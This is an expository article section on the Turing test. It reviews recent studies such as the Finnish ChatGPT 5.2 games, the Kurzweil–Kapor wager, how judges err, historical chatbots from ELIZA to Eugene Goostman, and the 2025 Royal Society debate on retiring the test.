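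A study from Finland makes it harder to blame the time limit. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They expected the model to lose because language models are trained on far less Finnish than English, and because spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. They recruited 36 participants through Tampere University's database, and each judged one game while playing the human contestant in another. After each question, the judge saw both answers side by side and said which contestant seemed human. Judges gave their final verdict after at least three questions.

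The model also wrote its own prompt. Segersven and Henttonen gave it the description of the experiment that participants received and asked it for instructions that would let a language model play convincingly. They added only a requirement that each answer be about as long as the human contestant's. This comes closer than the San Diego experiments to testing whether a model can work out for itself what seems human. But the length requirement gave the model some help, because it revealed something about the rival's answer that a contestant in Turing's game would not know.

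In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen subtract the wrong verdicts from the right ones and divide by the total, so 0 means guessing and 1 means every judge was right. The score was 0.03, which did not differ significantly from 0, so ChatGPT 5.2 passed under their preregistered rule. But with only 36 games, the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. The top of that range corresponds to judges being right 68% of the time, so this pass is a null result from too few games.

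They did not include a weak control program either, although their data partly make up for this. Judges gave 178 verdicts on individual questions. When they relied on language, typically by taking colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, they were wrong significantly more often than right. When they looked for a personal life behind the answers, or for the known habits and limits of language models, they were right more often than wrong. This suggests that some judges noticed real differences but misread them, and that their mistakes cancelled out other judges' successes. A score near 50% can therefore hide differences that judges could learn to use.

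Even so, judges without a time limit caught GPT-4-Turbo in nearly every game but did no better than chance against ChatGPT 5.2. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but removing the limit is evidently not enough to expose a language model. The length of a game is also a poor measure of how many questions judges ask. The Finnish judges each asked about five questions in half an hour or more, only about one more than a typical judge in San Diego asked in under five minutes.

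In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, longer conversations went with slightly more accurate verdicts, but the relationship was not significant overall. It was significant for LLaMa, and significant in the opposite direction for ELIZA. In their fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. The cleanest comparison available is LLaMa's 9-point drop among Prolific workers in the longer games, but the margin of error is 11 points, so the true effect could be nothing or as much as 20 points.

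Tests with other kinds of conversation have not found a clear effect either. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real group discussions from ones that language models had generated. The researchers expected longer discussions to be easier to judge, but found no significant effect of length overall. *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue, found no significant trend with length. These results don't prove that time makes no difference. Measuring its effect would require several hundred games with randomly assigned time limits and the same model, prompt and kind of judge throughout.

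### The Kurzweil and Kapor wager

All these games are short compared with those in a 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. In *Bet 1*, Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

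Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, for a total of 24 hours of questioning per trial. The judges must not know the human candidates personally or by reputation. Every candidate, human or computer, may invent a life story.

The computer has to meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must call it human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people. The second condition guards against lenient judges, because a judge who calls all four candidates human must still rank them.

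A committee of three picks the judges and sets the detailed procedure. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, hold two of the seats and choose the third member together. The rules do not require expert judges, but the committee could appoint them.

This tests a program much more thoroughly than five minutes of small talk, but three judges are very few. A program with a 30% chance of fooling each judge would persuade at least two of the three in about 22% of trials. The rules require at least three trials in each session but do not specify how to combine their results. If one success in three is enough, this program would meet the first condition 52% of the time. If it has to succeed in all three, its chance falls to 1%. The ranking requirement would lower both figures. Even a program that judges could not tell from a person might fail by bad luck, because it would not outrank enough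 of the people every time.

The bet remains open. GPT-5's fifteen-minute games do not settle it, because the rules require two-hour interviews and a ranking against three people. Kurzweil or the committee can call for a test before the final one in 2029, but whoever calls for it must fund it. In May 2026, La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* still described a pass by 2029 as Kurzweil's prediction. Barnett (2020) asked on the forecasting website Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, whether a machine would win the bet for Kurzweil. The forecast stood at 85% in October 2025.

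## The human judge

A Turing test score is a count of judges' verdicts, so it depends on what the judges know and expect as well as on the machine. In San Diego, the same model with the same prompt scored up to 21 points lower with undergraduate judges than with Prolific workers. Rathi, Bergen and Jones say in *Judging the Judges* that the test also evaluates the judge. A good judge needs an accurate idea of how people and machines behave, because a useful question is one the two would answer differently.

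Rathi and colleagues tested whether different judges would reach the same verdicts on the same conversations. The conversations came from the two-party games in which most undergraduates had taken GPT-4o, with its best persona, for a person. Another 50 participants from the same population each read 50 transcripts and gave their own verdicts. The original judges had been right in 64% of games and the readers were right 60% of the time, which is not a significant difference. But the readers agreed with the original judge only 68% of the time, when 50% would be expected by chance. In an earlier version of the study, the readers came from a different population from the judges, and agreement was 55%. Rathi and colleagues suggest that people from similar backgrounds share ideas about how an AI talks.

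### Two opposite errors

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, reported in 1966 that many users thought it understood and empathized with them.

The confederate effect is the error of taking a person for a machine. Confederates are the hidden human contestants in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest. In *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, Shah and Henry trace the effect to the first contest in 1991, where a confederate knew so much about Shakespeare that they were judged to be a machine.

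One judge in the 2003 contest made both errors, rating a male confederate "definitely a machine" and a chatbot called Jabberwock "probably a human". Shah and Henry later showed the transcripts to schoolchildren aged 8 to 12 and to university students. Only 4 of the 25 people who read the man's conversation thought he was a machine, while 19 thought the judge was one. Of the 24 who read Jabberwock's conversation, 21 recognised the machine, including all 12 children. These two scores therefore reflected the judge's peculiarities more than the contestants'. However, some people do sound mechanical in some conversations. When 31 people read the same man's conversation with another judge, 19 agreed with that judge that he was a machine.

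Both errors also occurred in the San Diego games that Rathi and colleagues studied. Judges took 29% of the human contestants for AI. One judge was completely confident that a person was an AI, partly because the judge thought nobody would bring chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving meal with friends. Another was just as confident that GPT-4o was human, because it typed "hbu" and "prob".

A more suspicious judge will make fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second, without getting any better at telling people from machines. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, separate these two things with signal detection theory, which distinguishes a judge's sensitivity from their bias. If H is the share of people the judge calls human and F is the share of machines the judge calls human, then

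sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. A judge who guesses has a sensitivity of zero. Negative bias means that the judge leans towards answering "human".

In San Diego, the original judges called 71% of people and 40% of machines human, which gives a sensitivity of 0.81 and a bias of −0.15. The readers called 73% of people and 47% of machines human, which gives a sensitivity of 0.69 and a bias of −0.27. They were slightly worse at telling people from machines and somewhat more inclined to say "human". The pass rate in a two-party test depends on both sensitivity and bias. In a three-party test, a judge who mistakes the machine for the human also mistakes the human for the machine.

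### The Finnish games

The Finnish test of ChatGPT 5.2 shows how a widely shared mistake can affect a result. Segersven and Henttonen report the identification ratio, a standard measure in sociologists' imitation games, which is the number of right verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total. Here it was (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. Judges always had to choose a contestant, but Segersven and Henttonen counted a verdict as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest of four confidence ratings. When no verdicts are undecided, the machine's win rate is (1 − ratio)/2, so GPT-4.5's 73% win rate in San Diego is equivalent to a ratio of −0.46, and GPT-4-Turbo's single win in 37 games in New Zealand to a ratio of 0.95.

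Earlier imitation games in Finland gave another reason to expect ChatGPT to fail there, because even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority.

The prompt that ChatGPT wrote for itself described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35, used to typing quickly on a phone. The stated aim was to be credible as an ordinary person rather than to seem intelligent or helpful. The prompt recommended short answers, incomplete sentences, everyday expressions and small inconsistencies, and allowed the character to forget details or be evasive. It warned against lists, balanced arguments, constant friendly validation and understanding everything too quickly.

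This is a good list of the habits that give chatbots away, and the character resembles the persona that Jones and Bergen had to supply in San Diego. ChatGPT 5.2's prompt evidently reflected judges' expectations better than the San Diego models' play did without a persona. But Segersven and Henttonen had asked the model directly for a convincing prompt, which is easier than working out the need for one during a game. The model may also have learned from published discussions of earlier Turing tests.

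Of the judges' 178 verdicts on individual questions, 66 were correct, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. Segersven and Henttonen sorted these by what the judge had relied on:

| Basis of the verdict | Verdicts | Identification ratio | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a self, such as memories, feelings or tastes | 73 | 0.14 | +10 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typos | 58 | −0.35 | −20 |
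| Known or presumed habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 | +7 |
| Evidence of a body and physical surroundings | 14 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 | −1 |

Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. Sixteen judges mentioned it in 23 verdicts, always as a sign that a contestant was human. Of those verdicts, 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. One judge asked what advice the contestants would give their 10-year-old selves. One answer recommended exercising earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18, and the other recommended worrying less about what people think. The judge chose the second as the human's because it lacked a comma and contained "mee", a spoken form of a Finnish verb.

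ChatGPT's answer was usually the one that seemed colloquial, so a judge who took slang as a sign of a machine would have identified it easily. In imitation games between groups of people, language is usually the most accurate cue because outsiders get the local way of talking wrong.

The evidence that the other approaches helped is weaker. The gain from technical probing fell just short of significance (p = 0.059), although a table in the paper lists it as significant. Questions about the self produced a significant gain (p = 0.043), but this was one of five comparisons, and the comparison group included the poor verdicts about language. The two researchers also initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the verdicts. Although relying on signs of a self was one of the better approaches, judges who had done so at least once were less confident in their final verdict.

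### What goes into a result

Segersven and Henttonen argue that a Turing test result depends on at least four components. The first two are the model's prompt and its competence in the subject. The third is the knowledge that the human participants share, which helps a judge recognise another member of the group. The San Diego undergraduates used such knowledge when they asked about lunch on campus. The fourth is the judges' AI literacy, or how well they understand what AI systems can and cannot do. A judge who knows Finnish life well can still fail because they believe that a language model cannot write slang.

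The fourth component is plausible, but Segersven and Henttonen did not measure it in Finland. They inferred it from the judges' reasons and could not link the games to participants' answers about their AI use. Of the 66 people who registered, 83% used language models, so familiarity evidently did not correct the belief about slang. Rathi and colleagues likewise found that people who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate. Their readers also did not improve over 50 transcripts, but they received no feedback. If AI literacy matters, it probably consists of specific, current knowledge of how models write, which people can lack even if they use a chatbot every day.

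Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular social world, not machine intelligence in general. Their conclusion makes Jones and Bergen's "humanlikeness" more specific, because a contestant that seems human to one group may not seem human to another.

### Imitation games between people

This view of the test comes from the British sociologist Harry Collins, who replaced the machine with a person from outside the judge's group. In the late 1980s, he ran imitation games to try to show that women were better than men at detecting men pretending to be women. In *Expertise revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2016) call the attempt fruitless. They blame a noisy design and a difference that was probably small, since men and women know a good deal about each other's lives.

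From 2004, Collins and Robert Evans used the games to study what they call interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a practice as its practitioners do without being able to do it. They tested colour-blind people, people with perfect pitch and people blind from an early age. In one version, a blind judge questioned a blind person and a sighted person pretending to be blind. In the other, a sighted judge questioned a sighted person and a blind person pretending to be sighted. Arsal and colleagues recount that the blind participants were better at pretending. This is probably because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while most sighted people spend little time with the blind.

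Collins also played the pretender himself. For more than 30 years he had studied the physicists who look for gravitational waves, but he could not do their work. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) describes how he and a real physicist each answered seven questions set by an expert. Nine researchers in the field then tried to pick out the physicist. Seven were unsure and two chose Collins, an identification ratio of −0.22. It helped him that the rules excluded mathematical questions, that nobody asked about his life as a physicist, and that the organisers edited out obvious signs of style. Collins later took a longer test with eight technical questions. He reports in *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* that his marks compared well with the physicists'.

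A language model is in a similar position to Collins, since it has learned from practitioners' writing without doing their work. Passing as a physicist is good evidence that it can talk like one, but Collins could do that too without having the skills to build a detector.

### Judges who know the subject

A specialist judge can ask questions an outsider would not think of and notice when an answer is slightly wrong. *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) describes a pilot study in which rock climbers tried to distinguish ChatGPT-4 from a fellow climber. The model was convincing in several areas, including climbing jargon and factual knowledge, but less convincing about bodily and emotional experiences, such as fear and the discipline of training.

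In San Diego, questions about human experiences were among the least useful. The climbers may have done better because they knew what fear on a rock face is like and could recognise a generic description of it. They were also testing an older model. In Finland, judges who looked for signs of a body and physical surroundings did no better than chance against ChatGPT 5.2, but they tried this only 14 times and shared no particular expertise. A fair comparison would have climbers judge a newer model.

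Specialist judges do not always use their expertise. In *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game*, Segersven and Mannila describe a judge, a programmer, who asked two contestants what they did when they were stuck. The judge correctly preferred the answer that began by saying it depended on the problem, which fits a programmer's experience. But the judge also suspected the other answer because its commas made it read like a list, which someone with no programming experience could have noticed too.

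The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum helped develop expert systems, programs that use a large store of specialist knowledge to solve problems in a narrow field. He complained that a judge in Turing's game has to combine many kinds of ability into a single verdict about humanness. Because the game mainly tests breadth, he wanted a separate test of the quality of reasoning, with judges who were among the best scientists in their fields.

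Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, proposed a test in three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, a member of the US National Academies questions a fellow member and a computer without knowing which is which. The judge can set problems and ask for explanations or theories, as one might with a colleague. The organisers may restrict the conversation to the field's technical language, so that a machine does not fail because it is poor at ordinary conversation. The computer meets the challenge if at least one of the three judges cannot reliably tell it from the human member.

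This test comes closer to measuring sapience than small talk does, because the judge looks for good reasoning and can recognise it. But the pass mark is lenient, so a pass means little without many rounds. If each judge made a single choice and was right 80% of the time, at least one of the three would be wrong in 49% of trials. Feigenbaum does suggest repeating the game with different pairs of scientists.

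The Feigenbaum test also cannot measure progress beyond the level of the best human experts. Feigenbaum pointed out that an "ultraintelligent" computer would be easy to spot because it would offer theories and solutions that no person had reached. Such a computer would fail the test for much the same reason as the Shakespeare enthusiast in 1991.

### Changing expectations and a fixed panel

Scores from different years may also differ because judges' expectations have changed. The evidence for such a change is mostly indirect, since nobody seems to have tested one program on comparable judges over several decades. Some of Weizenbaum's users credited ELIZA with empathy, whereas the readers in Rathi and colleagues' study identified it as a machine 88% of the time. These findings are hard to compare, though, because Weizenbaum's users were not trying to identify a machine.

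Programs' abilities have changed, and judges' beliefs about them may lag behind. Colloquial Finnish would have been a reasonable sign of a person when programs could not write it. If the public learns that programs can now write it, ChatGPT 5.2 could score lower with the same prompt. A researcher who looked only at the scores would think the program had got worse.

A fixed panel, with the same judges for every program, would solve some of these problems by removing the differences between groups of judges. If every judge talked to every program, an unusually perceptive or gullible judge would affect all the scores alike, and it would take fewer games to detect a difference between two programs.

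But the judges on a fixed panel would still change. They would use chatbots between sessions, read about them in the news and perhaps learn from the games. Replacing them with new people of the same age and education would avoid the effects of practice, but the new judges would bring the expectations people had that year. A fixed panel can also repeat a shared mistake. The Finnish judges might keep rewarding slang every year, which would make the test more reliable but no more valid. Developers who knew the panel's tastes could also tune their programs to suit them.

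Judges on the same panel can still ask questions of very different difficulty. Arsal and colleagues avoided this in their own game by setting one question themselves. Blind and sighted people described what they would think about while crossing a street, once sincerely and once pretending to belong to the other group, and judges assessed the written answers. This makes the judges' tasks comparable but removes the follow-up questions that make Turing's game hard to prepare for.

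Researchers could measure the change in expectations directly by including an old program in every new test. LLaMa-3.1-405B would suit this because its weights are public, so no company can withdraw it as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5. If its score fell with the same prompt and the same kind of judges, the judges must have changed. Researchers could also give old transcripts to new readers, since Rathi and colleagues found that readers were about as accurate as the people who had asked the questions. But old transcripts would not show whether judges had learned to ask better questions.

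A program is the only judge that would not change at all. Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the San Diego transcripts, and it was significantly less accurate than people. It also classified GPT-4o with its best persona as human more often than it classified real people as human. Even a better program would keep judging by what it had learned about machine writing in training, while newer models learned to write differently.

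## Scores and disputes from ELIZA to the 2025 Royal Society meeting

Turing test scores go back more than fifty years. The table lists the best-known results from before the San Diego experiments, and its last column gives the share of verdicts in which people took the program for a human.

| Year | Program | Format | Taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | PARRY | Psychiatrists read interviews with the program and with real patients | About 50% |
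| 1991 | PC Therapist | Ten judges ranked eight contestants after about seven minutes with each, on one topic | 50% |
| 2011 | Cleverbot | Volunteers chatted for four minutes, and an audience voted too | 59.3% (people: 63.3%) |
| 2012 | Eugene Goostman | Judges questioned hidden contestants for five minutes | 29% |
| 2014 | Eugene Goostman | Thirty judges questioned a person and a program at the same time for five minutes | 33% |
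| 2023 | Several language models | Players of an online game chatted for two minutes | 40% (people: 73%) |

These figures are not comparable. Test formats and the characters that programmers chose explain much of the apparent decline in how humanlike programs were after 2011, when language models were replacing chatbots built on stock replies.

### ELIZA and PARRY

ELIZA has no score from the 1960s, because Weizenbaum's users were talking to it rather than testing it. Hutchens (1997) explains in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* that one part of the program picked keywords and phrases out of what the user typed, and another used a script to turn them into a reply. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who draws patients out by reflecting their own words back to them. When a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA swapped the pronouns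 and answered, "Your boyfriend made you come here". When she mentioned her mother, it replied with a question about her family. Such a therapist can talk for a long time without showing any knowledge of the world, so the role hid ELIZA's lack of knowledge.

People's reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum. Some practising psychiatrists believed that it could grow into an almost fully automatic therapy, and his secretary asked to be left alone with it. Others thought the program had shown how computers could understand language in general.

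To test a theory of paranoia, Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program designed to behave as the theory predicted. PARRY kept track of the conversation and of its own simulated state of mind, and responded angrily if the interviewer provoked it. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, calls Colby's study of the program perhaps the first controlled experiment modelled on Turing's game. Psychiatrists read interviews with PARRY and with paranoid patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart.

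These judges were experts, but paranoid patients often ignore questions or change the subject, so PARRY's failures to understand looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing his own model of infantile autism, which never responded and so needed only a typewriter with no computer attached. The psychiatrists were also only reading, so they could not follow up a strange answer. Their verdicts were reasonable evidence that PARRY resembled a paranoid patient, which is what Colby wanted to know, but poor evidence that it understood anything.

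Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a better program of the same period, would have done much worse in a Turing test. It controlled a simulated robot in a world of toy blocks, and could carry out typed instructions, answer questions about the blocks and explain why it had moved one of them. Hutchens thought it the most advanced of the early systems, but saw that it had no chance in the test because it could talk only about blocks.

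### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, promised $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test and a smaller prize each year for the most humanlike entry. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991, and Shieber was one of the referees. Because the organisers knew that no program could pass in open conversation, they limited each contestant to a single topic and told the judges to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile".

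Computer faults reduced the human contestants from four to two and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. The judges ranked the two people and six programs from least to most human, then drew a line between the machines and the humans. Five of the ten judges (50%) put the best-scoring program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, on the human side. Across all six programs, judges made this mistake in 8 of 60 verdicts (13%).

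The scoring also encouraged mistakes. The judges knew that at least two contestants were human, and after the breakdown there were exactly two. A judge who mistook one of the people for a machine therefore had to label a program human to reach two. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, replied that this could account for only two of the errors.

Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", a style rather than a subject. His program mostly repeated the judge's words with the pronouns changed and added stock phrases. It often produced nonsense, which can pass for whimsy. Shieber named this strategy "PARRY's finesse" after Colby's program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own entry. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later, or ask the same question several times, but the rules allowed neither.

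The organisers lifted the restrictions in 1995, and according to Hutchens the programs did considerably worse. The judges that year all worked in the computer industry, mostly as journalists, so the rule change may not have been the only cause. PC Therapist won again, ahead of an entry by Thomas Whalen that Hutchens considered more sophisticated. Whalen's character was a barely literate night cleaner who never read newspapers and missed prime-time television, which gave him a reason not to know things. The program told judges that the cleaner's boss suspected him of stealing a radio, and it answered well as long as they asked about that. Whalen believed he lost because he refused to use irrelevant replies, which judges tolerated better than "I don't know".

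Hutchens tried to show that the contest was futile by writing an entry in one month. The entry, HeX, won in 1996. He had found from transcripts of earlier contests that the clearest giveaway was a program repeating itself word for word, so he made sure that HeX never did. It had jokes ready for judges who asked it to do sums or typed nonsense words. If it had no suitable reply, it fell back on hundreds of templates and a generator of random babble.

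The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky offered $100 to anyone who could stop what he called an "obnoxious and unproductive" publicity campaign. Loebner declared him a co-sponsor, arguing that a grand prize winner would end the contest and Minsky would then owe the winner the $100. The contest last ran in 2019, and no program had won the $100,000.

### Cleverbot and Eugene Goostman

Cleverbot reuses lines that people have typed to it. In 2011, at a student technology festival in Guwahati, India, thirty volunteers each chatted for four minutes with either a person or Cleverbot. An audience watched the conversations on large screens and voted along with the volunteers. Cleverbot scored 59.3%, only four points below the 63.3% for people, but many of the voters could not ask their own questions. The low score for people also suggests that voters found it hard to identify either humans or machines.

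Eugene Goostman scored 29% in 2012 and 33% in 2014. These are the table's only two results for the same program in a similar format, and even they cannot show progress. With thirty judges, each verdict counts for 3.3 percentage points, so the rise amounts to roughly one judge's verdict. The 95% interval for the 2014 score runs from about 19% to 51%.

The later test took place at the Royal Society in London, where Kevin Warwick, then a professor at the University of Reading, announced that a program called Goostman had passed. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, reported that Goostman had fooled 10 of the 30 judges. Shieber (2014), in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed*, objected that each judge had only five minutes for two simultaneous conversations. One of the judges, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, estimated that this allowed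 four or five exchanges with each contestant.

Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot Eugene duped the judges* credits the program's success to light-hearted, eccentric replies and humanlike errors. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows how such replies look to a less patient judge. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, Goostman said it could not choose right now and asked where he was from. It said a camel had "something between 2 and 4" legs, perhaps three, then asked about his job. It said a millipede had two, although Chernobyl mutants might have up to five. When he asked about an ant, it repeated its answer about the camel.

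Goostman's joke about Chernobyl suits a boy from Ukraine, and its questions about the judge steer the conversation to easier topics. A child writing in a second language also has an excuse for missing the point. But Aaronson remarked that he knew how many legs a camel has when he was 13. One of his readers asked Goostman in Ukrainian where it lived, and it did not understand the question.

Aaronson used a public version of the chatbot, which may have been older than the one in the contest, and he ignored its attempts at small talk. Judges who only had time for friendly conversation would have seen it at its best. Vladimir Veselov, one of its creators, agreed that the conditions had made the task easier and said there had been no scientific breakthrough. Kurzweil too called the announcement premature, although he had a bet to win and people were already congratulating him.

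### Ten million conversations

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 1.5 million people played the online game of the same name in its first month and held more than 10 million conversations. Each chat lasted two minutes, with a limit of 100 characters per message and 20 seconds to write it, so each side usually sent four or five messages. Players correctly identified whether their partner was a person or a bot in 68% of games. They were right 73% of the time when the partner was a person and 60% when it was a bot.

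Jannai and colleagues compare the 68% with Turing's forecast of no more than 70%. But the 68% depends on how often the software paired players with a bot, which must have been in roughly two games out of five. If every partner had been a bot, the same players would have scored 60%.

The bots' characters used the same kinds of excuse as the earlier chatbots. Maria, a production worker from Rio de Janeiro, made mistakes in English, was bad at maths and refused to answer factual questions. Henry, a vet in Honolulu, rudely told people to use Google. Some bots left the chat if a player offended them. Players caught the bots only 54.7% of the time in conversations where someone commented on spelling, probably because many took a typo as proof that they were talking to a person. They caught the bots 68% of the time when the subject was a geopolitical conflict.

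Jannai and colleagues call the game the first statistically robust method for tracking the progress of AI bots. With ten million games, chance errors are tiny, but the 40% rate at which bots passed for human is an average over several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21 Labs' own Jurassic-2, playing many characters, including Moses. A higher rate the following year could therefore reflect a change in the mix of characters rather than better models. Many players also pretended to be bots, which lowered the score for humans.

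One way to compare two-party tests is to divide the program's score by the score for people. This gives 94% for Cleverbot and 55% for the bots of 2023, which makes the misleading trend look worse. Under signal detection theory, the players had a sensitivity of 0.87, close to the judges' 0.81 in San Diego's two-party games. But the players had less than half the time, and the people they met were often trying to mislead them, so the agreement may be a coincidence. No formula can correct for a restricted topic, a ban on trick questions or a character who is supposed to talk nonsense.

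### The test as a goal for research

After the 1991 contest, Epstein said that little progress had been made in the twenty-five years since ELIZA. Shieber thought this was a serious misreading, and compared the contest to an imaginary annual prize, first offered in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner has springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the wing in a year, so the next winner has bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the prize committee announces that there has been little progress. Meanwhile, Leonardo da Vinci and others have been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, but their work doesn't help anyone jump higher.

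Shieber did not object to prizes in general. The Kremer Prize, founded in 1959, offered £5,000 for a human-powered flight around a half-mile figure of eight, and a team won it in 1977. That prize had a clear purpose and set a task just beyond the technology of the time. The Turing test was so far beyond the technology of 1991 that the organisers had to restrict it until simple tricks could succeed. Shieber suggested that a committee award the money for important discoveries instead, as with a Nobel Prize.

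Other critics objected to the goal itself. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, in *Turing Test considered harmful* (1995), argued that passing was not a sensible aim for AI, and compared copying people to early attempts to fly by copying birds. Blay Whitby, in *The Turing Test: AI's biggest blind alley?* (1996), thought the test had inspired researchers at first and later distracted them from more promising work.

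In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), the cognitive scientist Robert French asked whether anyone needs computers that make spelling mistakes to seem human. He would have been happy with a machine that admitted to being a computer, declined questions about falling off a bicycle and then talked well about romantic poetry or the financial crisis. He pointed to chess, where progress had been easy to see without any imitation. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. By 2012, Pocket Fritz 4, one of the strongest programs for handheld devices, examined about 20,000. French listed discovering and proving new theorems worth publishing among the next challenges, and AI systems now do this.

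French also predicted that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because judges could always ask about the experience of having a body. Few judges ask questions as ingenious as one of his examples, in which the contestant must press the palms together with the middle fingers folded down, then try to part each pair of fingertips. A person who tries this finds that the ring fingers will not separate.

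The test probably did not lead many researchers astray. Shieber noted that few people in AI entered the Loebner contest, because they knew that winning it would not advance the field. Aaronson wrote in 2014 that AI researchers had not spent the previous decades on chatbots, and suggested that anyone wanting to gauge progress should look at machine translation, speech recognition or IBM's quiz program Watson. The contests used some research money, including part of $80,000 in grants from the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation. They had a clearer effect on the public, who heard in 1991 that AI had stood still and in 2014 that it had reached a milestone.

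The later history of language models supports Shieber's story. Companies trained them to predict text and then to be useful assistants, and the models became able to pass a five-minute test along the way.

### The replacements of 2015

In January 2015, a few months after the Goostman controversy, Marcus and other researchers held a workshop in Austin, Texas, on replacing the Turing test with several tasks. One task, proposed by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, was a set of Winograd schemas, named after SHRDLU's creator. Physics World's *The Turing Test 2.0* reports that Levesque worried metrics like Turing's encourage machines that act without thinking, and so draw effort away from true intelligence.

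A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. People find this easy, and a program cannot avoid the question by joking or pretending to be a 13-year-old. Each question has a correct answer, so the score does not depend on a judge's expectations.

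In the only full contest, held in 2016, the best entry scored 58%, well short of the 90% needed for the prize. By 2019, language models were scoring over 90% on the standard set of schemas. The schemas recorded progress much better than any conversational test had, but they saturated within three years. Researchers then argued about whether the models had acquired common sense or were exploiting statistical clues in the wording. School science exams, another of the proposed tasks, followed a similar course. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI's program Aristo correctly answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds.

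Marcus had proposed a "comprehension challenge", in which a program would watch a television show and answer questions about it. In his 2025 article, he says nobody has fully implemented it. Writing the questions and scoring the answers would take a lot of work. Testers would also have to keep replacing the questions, because viewers often post analyses of a popular show within hours.

Shieber had foreseen this difficulty in 1994. In a series of US government-funded contests in extracting information from text, he had seen entrants turn to keyword-spotting and templates because these suited the narrow task. He concluded that a behavioural test either is too hard to be useful as a contest or rewards something incidental. This is too pessimistic about measurement, because a narrow test can be informative until programs score near its maximum, and researchers can then write a harder one. But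 successive tests of this kind have no common scale, and none covers as much ground as an open conversation.

### The Royal Society meeting

On 2 October 2025 the Royal Society, which had hosted Goostman's test, held a meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. According to the University of Southampton's *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test* (2025), more than 175 people attended and over 1,000 watched online. Paul Marks reported in Communications of the ACM a consensus that the test should be retired as an unhelpful distraction, because people are too easily persuaded that a machine is intelligent.

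The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who hosted the meeting, said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Peter Millican, a philosopher at Oxford, said that ELIZA had shown deception to be much easier than people expected. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, argued that passing the test proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. She also cited Turing's student Robin Gandy, who recalled that Turing wrote his paper proposing the test quickly and with relish, as propaganda. Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, proposed that papers should have a half-life, and that the half-life of Turing's paper should be fairly short.

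The speakers overstated the argument from ELIZA. Weizenbaum's users were not trying to work out whether they were talking to a machine, and the San Diego judges, who were, usually identified ELIZA correctly. The argument is stronger as a warning about how people treat chatbots in daily life, which is how Marcus used it at the meeting.

*Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*, by the science writer Philip Ball, reports the same impression of near-unanimity, which may partly reflect who was there. *75 Years of the Turing Test*, by a blogger writing as malm, notes that few speakers came from industry and that William Isaac of Google DeepMind seemed somewhat isolated on the final panel. King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* (2025) records that a two-day Cambridge conference for the same anniversary reached a similar verdict.

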